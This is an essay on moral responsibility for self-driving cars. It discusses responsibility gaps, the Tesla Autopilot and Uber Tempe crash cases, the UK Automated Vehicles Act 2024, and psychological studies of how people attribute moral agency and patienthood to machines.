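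This account is weak because "supervision" covers very different things. The father can tell his daughter to stop before she rakes up the flowerbed, but engineers who update a taxi's software next month can't stop it from hitting someone today. Their authority over the car gives them a duty to look for faults and fix them, but it doesn't show that they are to blame for a fault that no reasonable amount of testing would have found. So Nyholm identifies the people who might be responsible, but perhaps none of them deserves punishment, and Danaher's gap could remain. Nyholm claims only that there is much less room for gaps than many writers think, and he accepts that a robot that had escaped human control would be a different matter.

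In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, Johnson and Miller argue that a description of a computer system can be dangerous if it leaves out the people who made it. They say that when we discuss responsibility, we should describe computers in ways that keep them "tethered" to the humans who create and deploy them. This is a demand about how to talk and organise things, so someone could accept it without deciding whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

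*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* points out that machines for which no human can fairly answer will go into use only if people decide to trust them and to do without ways of assigning responsibility. This is a good answer to the claim that learning machines will inevitably leave no human responsible for what they do. The article also describes a set of rules, from an effort that Miller led, under which the people who design, develop and deploy a system share responsibility for it.

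Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, similarly recommends that engineers and lawmakers design cars and laws together so that people always keep "meaningful human control", which doesn't require a person to be steering. He thought this would be hard to achieve with full automation, and he expected a human driver or supervisor to stay involved for another 10 to 15 years. Waymo removed the driver sooner than that, so the company has to show what control it still has.

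### Responsibility at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Nyholm suggests several questions for working out who is most responsible. For cars at three of SAE's levels, the answers are roughly these:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the driving? | The driver | Nobody continuously, but a person must respond to requests | The company |
| Who can stop the car or take over? | The driver, at any moment | The person, perhaps after several seconds | The company's system, though passengers may be able to ask it to pull over |
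| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | Mostly the maker's | The maker's | The company's |
| Who can best monitor how it drives? | The driver on one trip, the maker across many | The maker | The company |
| Who understands how it works? | The maker, and the driver in outline | The maker, and the person in outline | The company |

Even at Level 2, where people often assume that the driver must carry all the blame, some of it may fall on the maker. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

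McGee plainly neglected his job. But the victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and led drivers to expect too much of it. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. It also asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused in February 2026.

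The jury treated responsibility as something a driver and a company can share, as Nyholm does. It was judging what McGee did and how Tesla had designed and sold the system, so it didn't have to decide whether the car had done wrong. The punitive damages provide some retribution, but perhaps not much. Danaher observes that after the 2008 financial crisis, people were dissatisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

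The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 is harder to place on the scale. Uber was developing it to drive without a human, so SAE would class it as Level 4. But Uber had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel, and much like a Level 2 driver, she had to watch the road and brake if the software didn't. Federal investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone and kept looking down at it.

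Investigators gave the inattention of the safety driver, Vasquez, as the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly and doing too little to keep its safety drivers alert. The software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever the test system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

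Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and failed to do it, so this wasn't a responsibility gap. But she may simply have been the easiest person to charge. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that nearly always gets things right, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing that. If the company deserved more of the blame than the courts gave it, the problem was how responsibility was distributed, which Nyholm says is the question we should mostly be asking.

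Level 3 divides the driving between person and car most awkwardly. The person may look away from the road as long as he is ready to respond to a request to take over. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* misdescribes this arrangement when it blames the driver of a Level 3 car more for a crash than the driver of a Level 4 car, on the grounds that the Level 3 driver should have been paying attention. He is at fault if he slept through a request to take over. But if the car issued no request, and the road was one it was designed for, he did nothing that the system's makers had told him not to do.

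The commentary is more convincing about cars that warn each other by radio. It argues that if this system fails in ordinary traffic, responsibility shifts towards the designers, because the drivers could reasonably rely on it. The same reasoning applies to a Level 3 car that hits something without alerting the driver to take over. At Level 4, it applies to the whole journey, so a taxi passenger who reads a book throughout the ride has not neglected any duty.

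### How British and Californian law assigns the duties

Legislators can write this division of labour into law without deciding whether a car is a moral agent. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This definition of machine autonomy doesn't require the car to have a mind.

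The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which takes responsibility for how it drives itself. If the vehicle has a *user-in-charge*, a person inside who could take over, that person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself, but must take over when the vehicle issues a proper request. Vehicles that travel without such a person need a licensed operator. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

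An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. So British law has already closed most of the gap that Danaher thought was easy to close.

The 2024 Act also does something about the harder problem. A company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies as a result. Prosecutors can charge individuals as well as the company. This is narrower than making managers answer for everything their cars do, and fairer, because a manager who hides a fault has done something wrong herself, whatever we think about the car. But if everyone was honest and careful and the taxi still killed the child, there would be nobody to punish, though the parents would get compensation and perhaps an investigation.

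California's notices of noncompliance cover less serious matters, such as the illegal U-turn in San Bruno. A manufacturer that gets one from the police has to pass it on to the DMV, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. This works better than a fine for a bad turn, since the same software is probably making the same turn in hundreds of other cars. The notice doesn't imply that an engineer was careless or that the taxi knew the turn was wrong.

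### Decisions that should stay with people

Semler thinks some decisions require more than moral agency, so she rejects a view she calls Indifference. On that view, if a company built a taxi that was a moral agent, it might seem like prejudice to insist on a human for any job the taxi's software could do equally well.

One of Semler's examples is a mechanic who has to decide whether to let a customer whose cat is ill jump the queue. A machine without feelings could do this well if it understood the customer's reasons and weighed them against other people's. Another is a military commander who has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks a human should make this decision, even if a machine would make the same one. Soldiers and their commander need mutual trust and solidarity, and a commander who gets the decision wrong should have to live with the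 mistake.

She reaches the same conclusion about juries, because jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers. A machine could understand the evidence, but it could never be on trial, facing the punishment it was helping to impose. For a one-off medical screening, a machine that was a competent moral agent would be enough, but a patient with a long illness might reasonably want a doctor who can care about them.

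Most of what a taxi does is more like the mechanic's job. A cyclist needs the taxi to leave her enough room, and doesn't need a relationship with it. Deciding to let a fleet onto the streets, knowing that it will probably kill someone eventually, is more like the commander's job. If Semler is right, a person should make that decision, even if software could estimate the deaths more accurately.

Semler assumes that the human and the machine are equally good at the job, which limits what her argument can show. If a machine commander lost half as many soldiers as a human one, many soldiers would surely prefer it, however little it felt. Similarly, if driverless taxis killed far fewer children than human drivers do, it would be wrong to keep the human drivers just to give bereaved parents someone to blame. The company could instead name a senior manager with the power to take the taxis off the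 road, who would have to face the parents of any child a taxi killed.

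## Whether people see self-driving cars as moral agents or patients

If a self-driving taxi kills a child, her parents will probably decide whom to blame based on what kind of thing the taxi seems to be, without first working out what moral agency requires. Jurors, passengers and voters will judge it the same way. Psychologists study these impressions by asking people to rate machines alongside animals, objects and other people.

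### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, studied whether people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. About 2,000 people completed online surveys comparing 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey used one question, such as which of two characters is more able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Together, the surveys covered 18 mental capacities.

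Two dimensions explained nearly all the variation in the ratings. *Experience* covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. *Agency* covers self-control, planning, memory, thought and a few similar capacities. Respondents rated God high on agency but low on experience.

The survey also asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated much more strongly with agency (*r* = 0.82) than with experience (*r* = 0.22). Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated much more strongly with experience (*r* = 0.85) than with agency (*r* = 0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that people connect agency with being a moral agent and experience with being a moral patient.

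The first connection is partly built in, because "morality" was one of the seven capacities that made up the agency dimension. Thirteen characters are also very few for estimating a correlation. Still, the theory predicts that people who think a self-driving car plans but doesn't feel will be fairly willing to hold it responsible and not much troubled when someone smashes it.

### Doers and sufferers

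In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) argued from seven studies that people cast others as either doers or sufferers. Once we see someone as doing good or evil, we think of them as less vulnerable to having good or evil done to them. We also think of victims as less capable of doing good or evil. If this is right, people will see a car that has just run someone over as an agent and find it harder to think of it as something they could wrong.

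If people tend to see others as either agents or patients, they would find it easy to believe in an agent that isn't a patient, but that wouldn't show that one could exist. Adult humans are both agents and patients. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) objects that Gray and Wegner's account of morality, which always pairs a doer with a sufferer, is too narrow.

Experiments on harmful machines give typecasting mixed support. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a study of 720 people, reports that when an AI acted immorally, people saw it as more capable of acting immorally and attributed less moral patienthood to it, as typecasting predicts. But Swiderska and Kuester found in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) that people dehumanised harmful robots instead of seeing them as more human. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* similarly argues that people deny agency to those who do harm.

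These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because "agency" can mean different things. Someone could think a car did something terrible and, for that reason, think it has less rationality and self-control.

### How people rated a Tesla

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked people directly about a self-driving car. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 975 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant saw a random 13 of 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description.

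Fourteen of the entities were AI systems:

- the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika (for companionship) and Wysa (for mental health)
- AgentGPT, which carries out tasks on a computer
- the voice assistants Alexa and Siri
- the image generator DALL-E
- the game-players AlphaZero and Cicero, the second of which plays the negotiating game Diplomacy
- the robots Roomba (a vacuum cleaner), Spot (a four-legged industrial robot), Jennie (a puppy) and Sophia (a humanoid)
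- a Tesla "Full Self-Driving" car

The other twelve were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

Participants answered two questions on each of four qualities, using a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged each pair of answers.

| Quality | What the questions asked | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
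|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental agency | Can it plan and work towards goals? Can it exercise self-control? | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Can it feel pain? Can it feel pleasure? | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | How wrong would it be for it to harm a person? Would it deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome? | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla, 54.6 | 94.3 |
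| Moral patienthood | How wrong would it be to harm it? Does it deserve moral concern? | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

The Tesla scored significantly higher on moral agency than every other AI. Its score didn't differ significantly from the chimpanzee's, and only the corporation and the adult human scored clearly higher. On moral patienthood, every AI scored well below the ant. The Tesla scored about the same as Spot, lower than Jennie and Sophia, and higher than the other ten AIs.

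Participants rated the car as more of an agent than a patient, which is close to the disputed combination of an agent that isn't a patient. The corporation fit that combination more clearly, with very high moral agency and only moderate patienthood. The results don't show typecasting, since the adult human rated highest on both qualities. But they don't refute it, because participants rated each entity without hearing that it had done or suffered anything.

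The car in the study was described as changing lanes and recognising traffic lights "with human supervision", which fits SAE's Level 2 rather than a driverless taxi. People's high ratings are striking for a car with a supervising driver, but they don't show how people would rate one with an empty driver's seat.

The questions are also less precise than the philosophical terms. Someone might say it would be very wrong for the Tesla to harm a person because the injury would be terrible, or because the company would be at fault. A supplementary analysis suggested that people weren't just rating the owners and developers, though Ladak and colleagues want future studies to measure this separately. The ranking is another reason for caution, because the chimpanzee scored higher on moral agency than the toddler, and few people would hold either criminally responsible. The river scored high on moral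 patienthood and very low on experience, so the patienthood questions seem to measure kinds of value beyond a being's own interests.

### How closely perceived mind and morality go together

Ladak and colleagues used almost 6,900 ratings of the AIs to estimate how a person's view of a machine's mind predicts their moral view of it:

Moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28*A* + 0.26*E*

Moral patienthood = 17.17 + 0.20*A* + 0.43*E*

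*A* is the person's rating of the machine's mental agency, and *E* is their rating of its experience. If two participants agreed on a machine's mental agency but one rated its experience 10 points higher, that participant would tend to rate its moral patienthood about 4 points higher. They would also tend to rate its moral agency nearly 3 points higher, although the 2007 theory connects moral agency mainly with planning and self-control.

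Ratings of mind only weakly predicted moral judgments, explaining 11% of the variation in moral agency and 18% of the variation in moral patienthood. By the formula for moral agency, someone who thought a machine had no mind at all would still give it 31.5 out of 100. When Ladak and colleagues included the animals, people and objects, and allowed the links to differ for AIs, the share of variation explained rose to 48% for patienthood but only 16% for moral agency.

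Cicero scored highest of all the AIs on mental agency, but it beat only Roomba and AlphaZero on moral agency. An obvious explanation for the Tesla's higher moral agency score is that a car, unlike a program for playing Diplomacy, can kill someone. Ladak and colleagues suggest this, and also that people may blame whatever is causally closest when they can't tell who is responsible, or may scrutinise machines more because they dislike machines making moral decisions. They didn't test any of these explanations. If the first is right, the Tesla's high score reflects the harm cars can do more than what people think goes on inside them.

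### Whether blame measures perceived moral agency

In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies to find what makes people see machines as moral agents. They point to humanlike behaviour, appearance and how an experimenter presents the machine, for example in text or on video. Observers' age and culture may also matter, as may a military or other high-stakes setting. They conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines.

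Much of this evidence is indirect because many researchers have measured something other than perceived moral agency, often blame. Tok and colleagues claim only that blame may be a sign that people perceive moral agency. Jaime Banks published a scale for perceived moral agency only in 2019, and few studies have used it. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), one part of the scale covers the machine's morality and the other covers its dependence on programming or human control.

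Blame may not measure perceived moral agency. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found that people blamed agents more for violating norms, in driving among other areas, and that this effect was the same for humans and machines. If blame measured perceived moral agency, this would mean that people see machines as moral agents as much as they do humans. But when people rated moral agency directly, the Tesla scored 40 points below the adult human.

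People can blame an AI more than a human even when they see less moral agency in it. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI. The paper suggests that people may condemn the AI more harshly because they think it can only do what it was programmed to do. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that an AI suffers none of the usual consequences of being blamed, and that people tend to blame AIs when it suits their own interests.

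*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people judged an action by either a human or a robot pilot. They rated the action about equally wrong in both cases but held the robot less responsible. The robot's average score for moral responsibility was still above the midpoint, although Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to hold a machine responsible at all. The difference between the two judgments also raises a doubt about the Tesla's score, since half of it came from a question about wrongness.

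### Whether calling a machine "moral" makes people think it feels

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worried that people would think a "moral" robot cares about them. An experiment could test whether people do think this, but none of the studies described here compared the same machine with and without the label "moral". One did test a different label.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave people short accounts of accidents. In one, a worker at a car plant was repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod went through his shoulder. Half the time "an autonomous fabrication robot" moved the rod, and half the time "a fabrication machine" did. The rest of the story was the same. In their second experiment, with 143 people, the word "robot" raised ratings of agency by 0.30 points and blame by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, but raised ratings of experience by only 0.01.

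A label can make people see more planning and self-control in a machine without making them see more feeling. The Tesla's scores fit this, because participants gave it a good deal of moral agency and hardly any experience. People also rated Replika and Wysa very low on the capacity for pain and pleasure, although the descriptions of both chatbots used the word "empathic". This suggests that warm language doesn't easily persuade people that software feels, but it isn't a proper test of the word, since nobody rated the same chatbots without it.

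However, Ladak and colleagues found that people who saw more experience in an AI also tended to see more moral agency in it. Calling a machine a moral agent might make people more inclined to think it feels, or thinking it feels might make them more inclined to hold it responsible. Their data can't show which.

More importantly, the experience questions in Ladak and colleagues' study asked only about pain and pleasure, not about caring. A passenger could think that a taxi feels nothing when someone kicks it and still vaguely believe that it is looking out for her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were worried about this vaguer belief, which these studies didn't measure.

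In a better test, researchers would describe the same taxi to everyone, calling it "safe" to half and "moral" to the rest, and then ask whether the taxi cares what happens to its passengers. They should also put people in a real taxi. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that the way researchers introduced a robot changed how much mind people saw in it when they took part online, but the effect did not replicate when people met the robot in person.

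### What perceptions affect

These ratings can't settle whether a car is a moral agent or a moral patient. Whether a car can feel pain, for example, doesn't depend on how many people believe it can. Dawtry and Callan changed people's ratings by changing the noun used for the machine in a story, even though the machine did exactly the same thing in both versions.

How people see a self-driving car can affect how they treat it and the company behind it. A driver who thinks her car understands what matters on the road may trust it too much and stop watching, which is dangerous at Level 2. People may also blame the car instead of its makers. In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more people blamed one party, human or machine, the less they blamed the other.

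Dawtry and Callan found no such shift. In their first experiment, people blamed the "robot" more than the "machine", but they blamed the human safety manager about equally in both cases. However, they had read that this manager was directly responsible for keeping workers safe. When a taxi hits a child, people may not have a named manager in mind, which would make it easier for the company to let the car take the blame.
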